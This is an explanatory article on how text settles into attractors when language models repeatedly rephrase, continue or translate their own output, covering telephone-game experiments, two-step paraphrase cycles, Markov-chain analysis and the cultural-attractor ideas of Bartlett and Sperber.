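# Attractors in chains of language-model text, and what they predict for agents that rewrite their own memory

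## What are a transmission chain and an attractor?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a word or a piece of a word at a time. A growing share of the text these models take in came from a language model, often the same one. When a model processes its own output again and again, the text often settles into a form that depends more on the model than on the original text. Researchers call this form an attractor, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

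*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model from Alibaba, to rephrase "We begin with a prologue" and keep all of its meaning. The model returned "We start with a prologue." When they gave it that sentence with the same instruction, it returned "We begin with a prologue." The output kept alternating between these two sentences and never produced other phrasings, such as "We open with a prologue" or "A prologue comes first."

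### The chain as a repeated function

A transmission chain is a sequence in which each participant receives the previous one's text, transforms it and passes it on. In the prologue chain, every participant was the same model, and each pass through the model counts as one step. At each step, the model's prompt (everything it receives as input) consisted of the instruction to rephrase and then the latest version of the sentence. The prompt did not include earlier versions. The model was also frozen, meaning its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output) stayed the same throughout. So only the text could carry anything from one step to the next.

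The whole process fits on one line:

text(t+1) = F(text(t))

Here t counts the steps, text(0) is the starting text, and F is the model together with its instruction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same formula for its chains of 50 steps. Because F includes the instruction, the same model gives two different functions under "rephrase this" and "continue this", and they may lead to quite different texts.

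F also includes a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. For each next word, the model computes a score z for every candidate, and the candidate's probability is proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two candidates' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always picks the highest-scoring candidate, which is called greedy decoding. The prologue chain used greedy decoding, so the same input sentence always gave the same output sentence.

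At higher temperatures the same input can produce different outputs, so F stands for a random draw from the possible next texts. The probability of each next text depends only on the current text, which makes the process a Markov chain.

### Where a chain can end up

The simplest attractor is a fixed point, a text that the transformation returns unchanged. Geng and colleagues found one when they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translate the prologue sentence into French and back. "Nous commençons par un prologue" came back as "We begin with a prologue", and every further round trip gave the same result. The "begin" and "start" pair is a two-step cycle, in which a chain alternates between two texts. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, 2025) observed a looser form of this alternation in every model they asked to paraphrase repeatedly.

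An attractor is a text, or a region of similar texts, toward which a chain moves from many different starting points. The starting points from which a chain reaches an attractor form its basin of attraction. Given the same sentence and instruction as Qwen, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turned "We begin with a prologue" into "The story commences with a prologue", then into "The narrative begins with a prologue", and then alternated between those two rewrites. The original sentence was in the attractor's basin but was not part of the attractor. Under Qwen, it was one of the two sentences in the cycle.

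The definition requires "many different starting points" because a chain can stop changing without having reached an attractor. If a photocopier reproduces every page exactly, every page is a fixed point, but there is no attractor because the last page depends entirely on the first. The French round trip may be closer to this case than to real attraction, since the sentence is easy and the model translated it faithfully. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to start several chains in different places and check whether they converge. Perez and colleagues measure the strength of attraction on a scale from 0, where the end of a chain depends fully on its start, to 1, where the start makes no difference.

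Chains can converge in some property of the text without converging in wording. A recipe and a court ruling, each faithfully rephrased a hundred times, will presumably never turn into the same sentence, but they could end up equally long or equally cheerful. Perez and colleagues tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. A chain can converge in one of these properties while it keeps changing in another.

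When F is random, a chain may never settle on a single text, but the share of steps it spends at each text can still converge. Suppose a model changes "begin" to "start" 90% of the time, changes "start" to "begin" 60% of the time, and otherwise leaves the word unchanged. In the long run, the chain will be at "begin" for 40% of steps and at "start" for 60%, whichever word came first. These shares are the stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that a further step leaves unchanged. This is written πP = π, where π lists the shares and P is the table of step probabilities. For "begin", the probability after a further step is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4.

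A process can have a stationary distribution that a given chain never approaches. The strict alternation between "begin" and "start" has a stationary distribution of half each, but anyone who knows the first sentence can tell which word will appear at step 1,000. If there are two groups of texts that a chain can enter but never leave, the group it ends in can depend on the starting text, so no single set of long-run shares describes every chain.

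The more practical difficulty is that a chain may not have run long enough to settle. Geng and colleagues ran 450 chains of GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps each at temperature 0.7. Each chain spent most of its time on a core of roughly ten sentences, which looks like attraction. But in the last 50 steps, 66% to 76% of the chains, depending on the source of the opening sentences, still produced at least one sentence new to that chain. They concluded that the chains had not reached a stationary regime. Anyone claiming that text "converges" therefore needs to specify what converged and over how many steps.

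### Drift with and without convergence

Drift is the accumulated change away from the starting text, whether or not it leads to an attractor. It is easily confused with convergence, but a text can drift a long way without converging. When Geng and colleagues ran Llama on the prologue sentence at temperature 0.7, it grew from five words to 24 by step 10 and 36 by step 50, by which time the prologue was "laying a solid foundation" for events to unfold logically. None of the versions they print occurs twice. Qwen at the same temperature converged almost immediately and hardly drifted, and was still swapping "begin" and "start" at step 50.

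The Llama chain might have been approaching an attractor. Its sentence had 35 words at step 40 and 37 at step 49, so the growth had slowed, and a longer run might have shown the chain settle in a region of long, padded sentences. Fifty steps aren't enough to tell. A chain would clearly drift without end if the model were told to add one new sentence at every step and always did so.

Whether a chain has an attractor therefore has to be tested separately from how far the text has moved from the original and how much of the original is gone.

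### Bartlett's stories and Sperber's attractors

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, described the transmission chain design in his book *Remembering* (1932) under the name "serial reproduction", and credited the idea to a conversation with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A participant read a story, waited 15 to 30 minutes and wrote it down from memory (Wagoner, 2015, *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*). The next participant read that version and did the same.

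Bartlett's best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale whose ending puzzled his British readers. A wounded man falls down at sunrise, "something black" comes out of his mouth, and he dies. In one chain, the "something black" became a black thing that rushed out, then a great black thing that flew out, then a soul that "fled black from his mouth". It then became an ordinary soul, and later a spirit leaving this world. In the last version, the man simply died. Each participant had made the passage a little more like expressions already familiar to people in Cambridge. Drawings changed in the same way. Over a series of reproductions, an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl became a black cat with whiskers and a ribbon.

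In the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), from a reissue of the book, Bartlett describes stories and designs passing from person to person until they reach "a thoroughly conventionalised form", which differs between groups. He compared a chain of Indian participants with a chain of English ones, and each changed the story in its own way. The end state depended on who passed the story on, much as the two models started from the same sentence and ended at different pairs.

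It is hard to know how common such endings were, because Bartlett selected the chains he printed and gave almost no statistics, for which later psychologists criticised him. His participants also worked from memory, so part of the change was due to forgetting. A language model asked to rephrase a sentence has the whole sentence available while it writes, so if the text still changes in a consistent direction, forgetting can't be the reason.

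The anthropologist Dan Sperber brought the word "attractor" into the study of culture. In *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (1996), he argued that passing something on normally transforms it, and that exact copying is the limiting case of zero transformation. This went against the usual assumption that tales and customs last because people copy them accurately. Near some points in the space of possible versions, called attractors, changes tend to be small and to cancel out, so the result looks like copying. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, give the example of a folktale that every teller alters but that stays recognisable because the alterations tend toward a canonical version.

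Their theory, cultural attraction theory, holds that much of culture's stability comes from these non-random transformations. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) go further in *Culture without copying or selection*, arguing that such transformations can create and maintain culture by themselves. In theories closer to Darwin's, more of the stability comes from faithful copying and from people selecting among versions. Both camps now accept that both kinds of process occur, but they disagree about how much each contributes.

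*What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) finds four meanings of "attractor" in the literature: a pattern in how individuals transform what they receive, a point around which versions cluster, a version that becomes more frequent, and an equilibrium. An attractor in one sense need not be an attractor in another. In a model of smoking that Buskell discusses, learners tend to shift their habit toward 5 or 25 cigarettes a day but prefer to learn from people who smoke 10. If that preference is strong enough, the population clusters at 10, even though learners don't tend to shift their habit toward that number. A simple chain avoids this complication because each participant has exactly one predecessor and so can't choose whom to learn from.

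Buskell also quotes Sperber's warning that an attractor is a statistical pattern and "does not physically 'attract' anything". This applies just as well to language models. Researchers who find that chains end up in a certain place still have to find out what in the model, the instruction or the text biases each step in that direction.

### Rewriting, conversing and retraining

A language model can receive its own output as input in several ways, and results from one may not hold for another. In a rewriting chain, each new text replaces the previous one, and the formula above describes this case exactly. Once a detail is lost, the model can restore it only from general knowledge or by a lucky guess.

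In a conversation, the model receives the transcript so far, or as much of it as fits, before it writes each reply, so the opening remarks can still influence much later replies. Because the transcript keeps growing, it can't be a fixed point in the strict sense, and a researcher looking for an attractor has to examine the subject or phrasing of the latest replies. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) tests replacing, appending and dialogue as separate conditions and studies the whole loop, because earlier work had shown that the loop's design can determine whether text converges, oscillates or keeps exploring.

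Retraining is a different process, in which developers train a new model on text that an earlier model generated, then use the new model to generate the next batch. The weights change, so each round has a new F. Models can lose performance over successive generations, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls model collapse. The paper reports that keeping real data in the training set as synthetic data accumulates can reduce this loss.

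In retraining, each generation usually inherits both the previous generation's weights and its data. *SIGMA* (2026) compares this setup with one in which training restarts from the same original model every time and only the synthetic data carries over. Even with these restarts, *SIGMA* found a mild, steady contraction across 50 generations, so text alone can carry some of the effect from one generation to the next. But every generation was still trained on that text, and a frozen model is not. Geng and colleagues also distinguish retraining from chains produced by a frozen model, and point out that nothing in the mathematics of a frozen chain prevents its sentences from becoming more varied. Evidence of model collapse is therefore only weak evidence about what happens when a frozen model repeatedly rewrites text.

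An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps. It often keeps notes that it reads in later sessions. If it also rewrites those notes, its memory passes through the same model repeatedly, as the sentence in the prologue did, but with new experience added between rewrites.

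## Does text passed from model to model converge?

In most experiments, text passed from model to model does converge, though usually in a property such as how rude or confident it sounds, not in its exact wording. How strongly it converges depends a lot on the instruction. Much of the evidence comes from the telephone-game study that Perez and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The study used six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral. All are far behind current models, so the exact numbers matter less than the general pattern, which experiments on newer models partly reproduce.

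### The telephone-game experiment

The researchers started from 20 human-written texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. They chose texts that covered a wide range. For example, the five comments were spaced roughly evenly between the least and the most toxic in a large dataset.

Each chain ran for 50 steps at a temperature of 0.8, under one of three instructions. At each step, the model had to reword the text it received without changing its meaning ("rephrase"), write an original text inspired by it ("take inspiration"), or carry on from where it ended ("continue"). Five runs for every combination of model, instruction and starting text produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 generated texts.

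Software then scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how positive or negative the individual words are. Difficulty is the Gunning-Fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Length is the number of characters.

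One of the comments was from a Vietnam veteran ending his friendship with an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard" who had mocked his combat record. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the comment still ended the friendship, but now because the other person showed "a lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". The "take inspiration" chain ended in a short essay about forming authentic connections, and the "continue" chain ended in a eulogy for a dear friend. Each step of a "continue" chain passes on only the newest passage, so the original comment was gone from the prompt by the second step.

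Across all the chains, toxicity quickly fell and clustered tightly near zero. Positivity kept most of its original spread under "rephrase" and changed much more under the other two instructions. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the small Llama, and longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini.

Perez and colleagues also tested whether later steps added to the effect of the first. For each model, instruction and property, they compared the 100 scores after step 1 with the 100 scores after each later step. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. In most cases this probability fell toward zero as the chain went on, though less often under "rephrase". The effect of one rewrite is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of fifty.

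Testing models for only one step can even rank them wrongly for a long chain. For one of the starting texts, under "take inspiration", Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than the small Llama's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. This is one starting text with five runs per model, so it's evidence that such reversals happen, but not that they are common.

### Finding the attractor with a straight line

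To estimate where a property is heading, the researchers plotted each chain as a point, with the score of the starting text on one axis and the score after 50 steps on the other. They then fitted a straight line:

final = I + s × initial

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. The slope would be 1 if every text kept its original score, and 0 if every chain had the same expected final score whatever its starting score.

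The line also gives a forecast for longer chains, on the assumption that another 50 steps would have the same effect as the first 50. Suppose that for positivity I = 0.4 and s = 0.2. A very negative text that starts at −0.8 reaches 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.24 after 50 steps. Putting 0.24 back into the formula gives 0.448 after 100 steps. The scores keep approaching the value that the formula leaves unchanged, which is

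a = I / (1 − s) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

This value is the position of the attractor. After k chains of 50 steps, the score is a + sᵏ × (initial − a), so each chain multiplies the remaining difference by s. The strength of the attractor is 1 − |s|, or 0.8 in this example. Strength is defined with the absolute value because the slope can be negative. Scores then alternate between the two sides of the attractor, but they still approach it if |s| is below 1.

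An attractor can be strong even if each step changes the text only slightly. If the pull is equally strong throughout the chain, a slope of 0.2 over 50 steps corresponds to a slope of about 0.968 per step, since 0.968^50 is about 0.2. Each rewrite would then close 3.2% of the gap between the text and the attractor. The first would move the text from −0.8 to about −0.76, a change that a reader comparing the two versions would probably not notice. After 22 steps, half the gap would be gone.

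There were 72 combinations of model, instruction and property, and in all of them the slope was small enough for the forecast to converge.

### What changes the pull

Less restrictive instructions led to stronger attractors. On the scale from 0 to 1, attractors were 0.22 to 0.42 stronger under "continue" than under "rephrase" (a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the statistical model is right). Attractors under "take inspiration" were intermediate in strength.

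These three instructions differ in more than the freedom they allow, so the researchers ran another experiment that varied only the freedom. They asked the small Llama to take inspiration from a text while making "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes. More freedom again meant a stronger pull on every property except length. The researchers suggest that length was an exception because "minor changes" limits changes to a text's meaning but not to its length.

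Higher temperature had a similar effect, but only where the instruction was restrictive. In the small Llama, it strengthened the pull under "rephrase" and "take inspiration" but made no clear difference under "continue". The researchers tentatively suggest that randomness weakens the constraints in a restrictive instruction, and that an open instruction has few constraints to weaken.

The pull was strongest for toxicity. It was weaker in GPT-4o-mini and the large Llama than in GPT-3.5, the small Llama and Mixtral. Two models are too few to establish that better models stay closer to the original.

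The position of the attractor also varied, though for toxicity it was close to zero everywhere. For positivity it was lower in the small Llama than in four of the other five models, and higher under the two open instructions than under "rephrase". For difficulty and length, the statistical analysis found no reliable differences in position between models, but it had little chance of detecting any because it assumed in advance that effects would be around one unit in size, which for length is a single character. The resulting intervals are about 5.5 units wide, almost exactly the width that assumption would give without any data.

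The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral and the large Llama to see what fine-tuning contributes. A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. Tuning strengthened the pull toward the attractor for toxicity and weakened it for difficulty. It also moved the attractors toward shorter and more difficult text. The attractors for toxicity and positivity hardly moved, so the models apparently tended toward inoffensive text before tuning. The researchers suspect that developers had already filtered the training data.

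When Mistral-7B and the small Llama took turns in a chain, the attractor often lay between those of the two models, but not always, so knowing each model's own attractor isn't enough to predict the pair's.

### Can the slope be trusted?

A straight line can represent only one attractor, but positivity ended up with two peaks for both Llama models because some chains became positive and others negative. For example, if four texts start at −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and the two negative ones end at −0.6 and the two positive ones at 0.6, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.8 and passes through zero. The formula then gives one weak attractor at 0, where no chain ended. If chains reached either peak at random, whatever their starting value, the slope would be close to 0 and the formula would give a nearly perfect attractor between the peaks. The small Llama's lower positivity attractor may therefore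 mean only that more of its chains became negative.

Other systems have many more than two end points. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) cites an experiment by Hintze and colleagues that repeatedly converted text to an image and back. The experiment's 700 chains converged to 12 visual motifs.

Strength also doesn't measure how close together the chains end up. If a model ignored its input and wrote about a random subject each time, the slope would be 0 and the strength 1, even though the final texts would have nothing in common. Part of the effect of temperature could come from randomness erasing the influence of the starting text without bringing the chains together. Ruling this out requires looking at the spread of the final scores as well, which did become very narrow for toxicity.

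A slope below 1 can also appear without an attractor. Suppose a model rewords every text but keeps its tone exactly, and the scoring tool makes errors that depend on the wording. A text that scored as extremely negative partly because of such an error will tend to score closer to average once it is reworded. This is called regression to the mean. If these errors account for a fifth of the variance in the starting scores, the slope will be 0.8, and the formula will give an attractor strength of 0.2. The risk is greater when researchers choose starting texts for their extreme scores, as they did here.

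But regression to the mean happens only at the first rewording, so in the example above the slope would be 0.8 after both ten and 50 steps. A steady pull with a slope of 0.968 per step would give 0.72 after ten steps and 0.2 after 50. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests compare later texts with texts that a model had already reworded once, so where the scores kept changing, regression to the mean can't be the full explanation. For positivity under "rephrase", where the distribution hardly moved, what looks like a weak attractor could be mostly noise.

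Perez and colleagues checked the method by fitting the line to only the first ten steps and comparing the prediction with the texts at step 50. The scores had moved toward the predicted attractors, and they were less spread out where the predicted strength was greater. This is good evidence that the estimates capture something real, because the fit did not use the later steps. However, the researchers judged the agreement by eye, comparing whole distributions rather than individual chains, and one predicted attractor fell outside the range of the plot. A harder test would be to start new chains at and around each predicted attractor and see whether they stay or return. The results held up in two other checks on the small Llama, one with 100 starting texts and the other with five phrasings of each instruction.

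Some chains changed abruptly. Under "continue", Mistral-7B sometimes began to fill its texts with hashtags. In one chain about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step, and by step 45 the text contained only hashtags with short descriptions. In chains like this, the length rose sharply and later returned to its earlier value. The researchers removed the hashtags before the main analysis, so the estimates for this model leave out its most abrupt behaviour.

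### Newer models

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, the model received a text and had to share the important parts with the next AI agent. In one experiment, they wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but different degrees of certainty, from "remains speculative" to "mathematical fact". They ran 100 chains from each version. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4.

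The final scores still depended slightly on the starting scores. The five most assertive versions began an average of 3.06 points above the five most hedged ones and finished 0.25 points above them, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92. Ghafouri and Ferrara point out that the most assertive texts changed more than the most hedged ones, and suggest that the model penalises overclaiming more heavily. A simpler explanation is that the assertive texts started further from 4.4 and so had further to move.

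The results were different for emotional intensity. The researchers wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to a new city, ranging from a flat announcement to one with capital letters and crying, and an AI judge rated their intensity from 1 to 7. All five became calmer, but they did not end at the same level, and their order changed.

| Post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 steps |
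|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

A line fitted to these five averages has a slope of 0.46 and puts the attractor at 0.54, which is below the bottom of the scale. It also predicts that another 100 steps would lower the average from 2.24 to 1.3. But the average dropped within about the first ten steps and then levelled off slightly above 2. The chains seem to have settled at several levels, and fitting one line to them produces a single attractor at an impossible value. With only one post at each intensity, it's impossible to tell whether the end level depended on the original intensity or on something else in the wording.

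These experiments used one model and one instruction. Asking a model to pass on the important parts encourages it to leave things out, so the strength of 0.92 can't be compared directly with the strengths under "rephrase". But as in the older study, texts with very different starting scores can end up close together, even with a model released long afterwards.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) covers more of the recent models but only five rewrites. An AI judge compared each version with the source, and its ratings shifted toward greater certainty between the first rewrite and the fifth in all four combinations of task and dataset. The trend was strong in one of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models and weak in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. This may be consistent with the Gemini result, where assertive texts became more cautious and hedged texts became more certain, because scientific and clinical writing tends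 to be hedged. Five rewrites are too few to show whether the rise would level off.

Gurkan and colleagues used computer programs to test whether any text would start repeating itself if it were altered enough times. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to change a short program that steers an agent around a grid, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, however well it worked, so selection for quality can't explain the outcome. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared, often with only details such as "left" and "right" swapped. There was no comparable convergence when they repeated the procedure with a conventional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code, so the repetition came from the language model and not simply from changing a program 300 times. The measure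 counts returns within each chain, so it doesn't show whether chains from different programs arrive at the same structures.

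## What happens to wording under repeated paraphrase?

When a model repeatedly paraphrases a sentence, the wording usually stays within a narrow range and often alternates between two versions. Whether a sentence recurs word for word depends mainly on how the model selects words and the length of the text. Studies that seem to disagree about this often count repetition differently.

### Two-step cycles

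Wang and colleagues had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences for 15 steps each. They tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, in English and four of them in Chinese. At each step the model wrote ten candidate paraphrases, and the researchers used the one it gave the highest probability as the input for the next step.

In one chain, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. At step 7 the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", at step 8 it "acts as a protection", and at step 9 it "serves as a safeguard" again. The sentences at steps 7 and 9 are identical except that the later one has the word "simple" before "majority".

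To measure this pattern, the researchers used edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a value d between 0 (identical) and 1. Their periodicity score compares each text with the one two steps earlier:

periodicity = 1 − average of d(text(t), text(t−2)), for t = 3 to 15

A chain that strictly alternates between two texts scores 1. In the filibuster chain, adding "simple" and a space changes 7 of 123 characters, so d is about 0.06 and this pair on its own would score 0.94. The average excludes the human-written original because the first comparison is between steps 3 and 1.

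In English, the larger Llama 3 scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. Wang and colleagues report an edit distance of 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. If texts two steps apart differed by that much, the score would be 0.32. The researchers also report a particularly strong cycle in both languages for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model they tested. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the smaller Llama 3 scored 0.72, higher than the larger one. Models with higher scores tended to stay closer to the original meaning.

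A text that never changes also scores 1, and one that changes very slowly scores nearly as much, so a high score alone doesn't establish a cycle. The researchers therefore compared every pair of texts in a chain. In every model, texts an even number of steps apart were more alike than texts an odd number apart.

### Why reversible tasks go back and forth

Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by noting that paraphrase is invertible, meaning that if B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B. Suppose the model gives A the highest probability of any wording. When the model receives A, the instruction to paraphrase rules out returning A, so it writes the next most probable version, B. When it receives B, A is allowed again and is still the most probable choice, so the chain returns to A and keeps alternating between the two.

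"Invertible" is meant loosely here, because attraction requires different inputs to produce the same output. In the prologue example, Llama turned both "We begin with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue" into "The story commences with a prologue", so the output doesn't reveal which sentence came before it. If a model instead paired up all sentences and always swapped the two in each pair, every sentence would be in a two-step cycle, but there would be no attractor, because chains that started in different pairs would never meet. The task therefore has to permit a return to an earlier wording, and the model has to favour some wordings over others.

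To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues tried four other tasks on the paragraphs:

| Task | Periodicity score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.80 |
| Polish the text | 0.86 |
| Make it simpler and clearer | 0.83 |
| Switch between informal and formal style | 0.65 |
| Translate between English and Chinese | 0.87 |

These scores support the explanation less than they seem to. In the style and translation tasks, the instruction alternates, so texts two steps apart are always in the same style or language. A high score means a round trip leaves the text almost unchanged, so the text is near a fixed point of that trip. Polishing and clarifying aren't obviously reversible, since reversing a polish would mean making the text rougher. A polished text might score 0.86 simply because the model has nearly stopped changing it.

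Experiments with newer models suggest that repeated rewriting can reach a fixed point, where the model returns the text unchanged. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to improve 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers over ten steps. They told it to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary synonyms. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a fixed point, after 2.6 steps on average. At the default temperature, 94% did, but only 56% came back unchanged at the last step, so many of these fixed points did not last under sampling.

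Whether the chain reaches a fixed point or a two-step cycle therefore seems to depend on the instruction. "Paraphrase this" requires a change even when the model already has its most probable wording, while "improve this if necessary" lets it stop. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) found a similar contrast in computer code when they had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 short Java programs for five steps. When they asked for better readability in general, the model soon made fewer changes. In programs whose names and comments they had made meaningless, the share of unchanged lines rose from 31% at the first step to 90% at the fifth. When they asked specifically for meaningful names, the model still renamed things in about 20% of lines in later steps, sometimes changing names back and forth.

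Neither study shows that different texts converge on the same wording. The first pass by GPT-5.5 had an average edit distance of only 0.06, so the abstracts settled very close to where they started. Peitek and colleagues tested for convergence directly by starting chains from three versions of each program: the original, the version with meaningless names and comments, and one without comments. After five steps, the similarity between any two versions was about 0.87, which they interpret as convergence toward a shared form. But the original and the version without comments had started at 0.98 and became less similar, while the other two pairs had started at 0.85 and hardly changed.

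### Sentences as states of a Markov chain

Geng and colleagues treat every possible sentence as a state of a Markov chain, with a probability for each move from one sentence to another. A state is recurrent if a chain that leaves it is certain to return eventually, and transient otherwise. In Llama's greedy prologue chain, the opening sentence is transient and the two rewrites that alternate are recurrent.

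Recurrent states come in closed groups, which a chain can't leave once it enters. The chain then keeps returning to every sentence in the group. If the number of possible sentences is finite, every chain ends up in one of these groups, though the theory gives no useful limit on how long this takes or how large the group is.

Under greedy decoding, once a chain repeats an earlier text exactly, it keeps repeating the same sequence from then on. Geng and colleagues took 450 opening sentences from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles and ran each for 50 steps on four models. With greedy decoding, the chains typically entered a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps.

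With sampling, a chain that returns to an earlier sentence doesn't have to repeat what followed, because the model can paraphrase that sentence differently the next time. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 different sentences in 50 steps when it started from book summaries or film scripts, and 31 when it started from news. A chain may also produce new sentences for all 50 steps, as Llama's growing prologue sentence apparently did. Over 500 steps, GPT-4o-mini's averages rose to between 104 and 163, but individual chains varied widely. Depending on the source, 5% to 11% of them used at most three different sentences in their last 50 steps.

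Sampling can disturb a text that has been stable for many steps. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly translated a sentence about a character in *Pride and Prejudice* into French and back. The English version soon settled on Elizabeth reading Darcy's letter "with a mix of emotions" and stayed the same until step 11, when "mix" became "mixture". The word changed back to "mix" at step 13. If the chain had ended at step 10, the sentence would have looked like a fixed point.

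A chain can keep producing new sentences after it has entered its recurrent group. By Kac's formula, the long-run average gap between visits to a recurrent sentence is 1/π steps, where π is the sentence's share of the stationary distribution. A sentence with a share of 5% returns every 20 steps on average, but one with a share of 0.01% returns only every 10,000. If a chain has thousands of such rare sentences, it can produce new ones for 500 steps without leaving the group.

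Geng and colleagues tested the formula by estimating π from the first half of each 500-step chain and predicting the gaps in the second half. The predictions correlated with the real gaps at 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the source. But the estimated stationary distribution was slightly worse than the first-half frequencies at predicting how often each sentence would appear. So sentences returned in a recognisable pattern, but the chains were still changing.

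### Longer texts

Chains that started with longer sentences often produced more varied paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini sampled paraphrases of sentences from book summaries, a chain produced about one more distinct sentence over 50 steps for each extra word in its opening sentence. The relationship was much weaker for film scripts, and with Llama it was weak for every kind of text.

Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on 450 whole paragraphs for 50 steps, again at a temperature of 0.7. The full paragraph rarely came back word for word, but sentences within it often did. "Hooray for best friends!" appeared 50 times, and "Suddenly, the ghost appears" appeared 41 times. Some longer sentences recurred nearly as often, including one about a woman with two children who is expecting a third, which appeared 46 times.

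Whole paragraphs repeat less often than single sentences in large part because they have more possible wordings. If a paragraph has ten sentences, and each independently takes one of two equally likely wordings at every step, the paragraph has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms. After 50 steps most of those forms will never have appeared, even though every sentence is repeating constantly. Real sentences aren't independent of their neighbours, and models also merge and split them, but the number of combinations will still grow quickly with length.

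Over 50 steps, the chains produced 20 to 27 distinct sentences for every sentence in the original paragraph, close to the 24 to 31 for sentences paraphrased on their own. A sentence inside a paragraph therefore seems to vary about as much as a sentence by itself, and the paragraph's greater variety comes mostly from having more sentences.

### Staying in one region without repeating

A chain may keep expressing much the same thing even if no sentence ever recurs. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, looked for this by measuring meaning instead of wording. The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at a temperature of 0.8 and started from one sentence, "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations."

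Under one instruction, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural and fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. No two of the versions Tacheny prints are identical, but phrases about music, such as "bridging cultural divides" and "unifying force", recur in new combinations. By step 50, the sentence described music as fostering connections "across cultures and time zones", apparently because "generations" had become "eras", then "time", then "temporal divides".

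Tacheny compared meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Tacheny then rescaled the similarity between embeddings to match human ratings, with 1 as the highest value. Consecutive sentences had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95. Similarity to the starting sentence levelled off near 0.75, so the text moved away from the original but did not keep moving away.

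Dispersion measures how tightly a group of texts clusters around its centre, which is the normalised average of their embeddings:

dispersion = largest value of (1 − similarity to the centre)

Tacheny grouped consecutive steps of the paraphrase chain as long as neighbouring texts had a similarity of at least 0.8 and the group's dispersion stayed below a chosen limit, with some allowance for outliers. Dispersion depends only on the text furthest from the group's centre, and it is 0 if every text has the same embedding as the centre. With a limit of 0.2, the chain had two groups. Steps 0 to 18 had a dispersion of 0.18, and steps 21 to 50 had one of 0.15. Tacheny concludes that paraphrase contracts toward a stable region.

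The other instruction was to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea "completely in an abstract way". Similarity between consecutive sentences was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the starting sentence was mostly below 0.2. The sentences did not form a group under any limit on dispersion. Changing the instruction removed the stable region, with the model and starting sentence unchanged.

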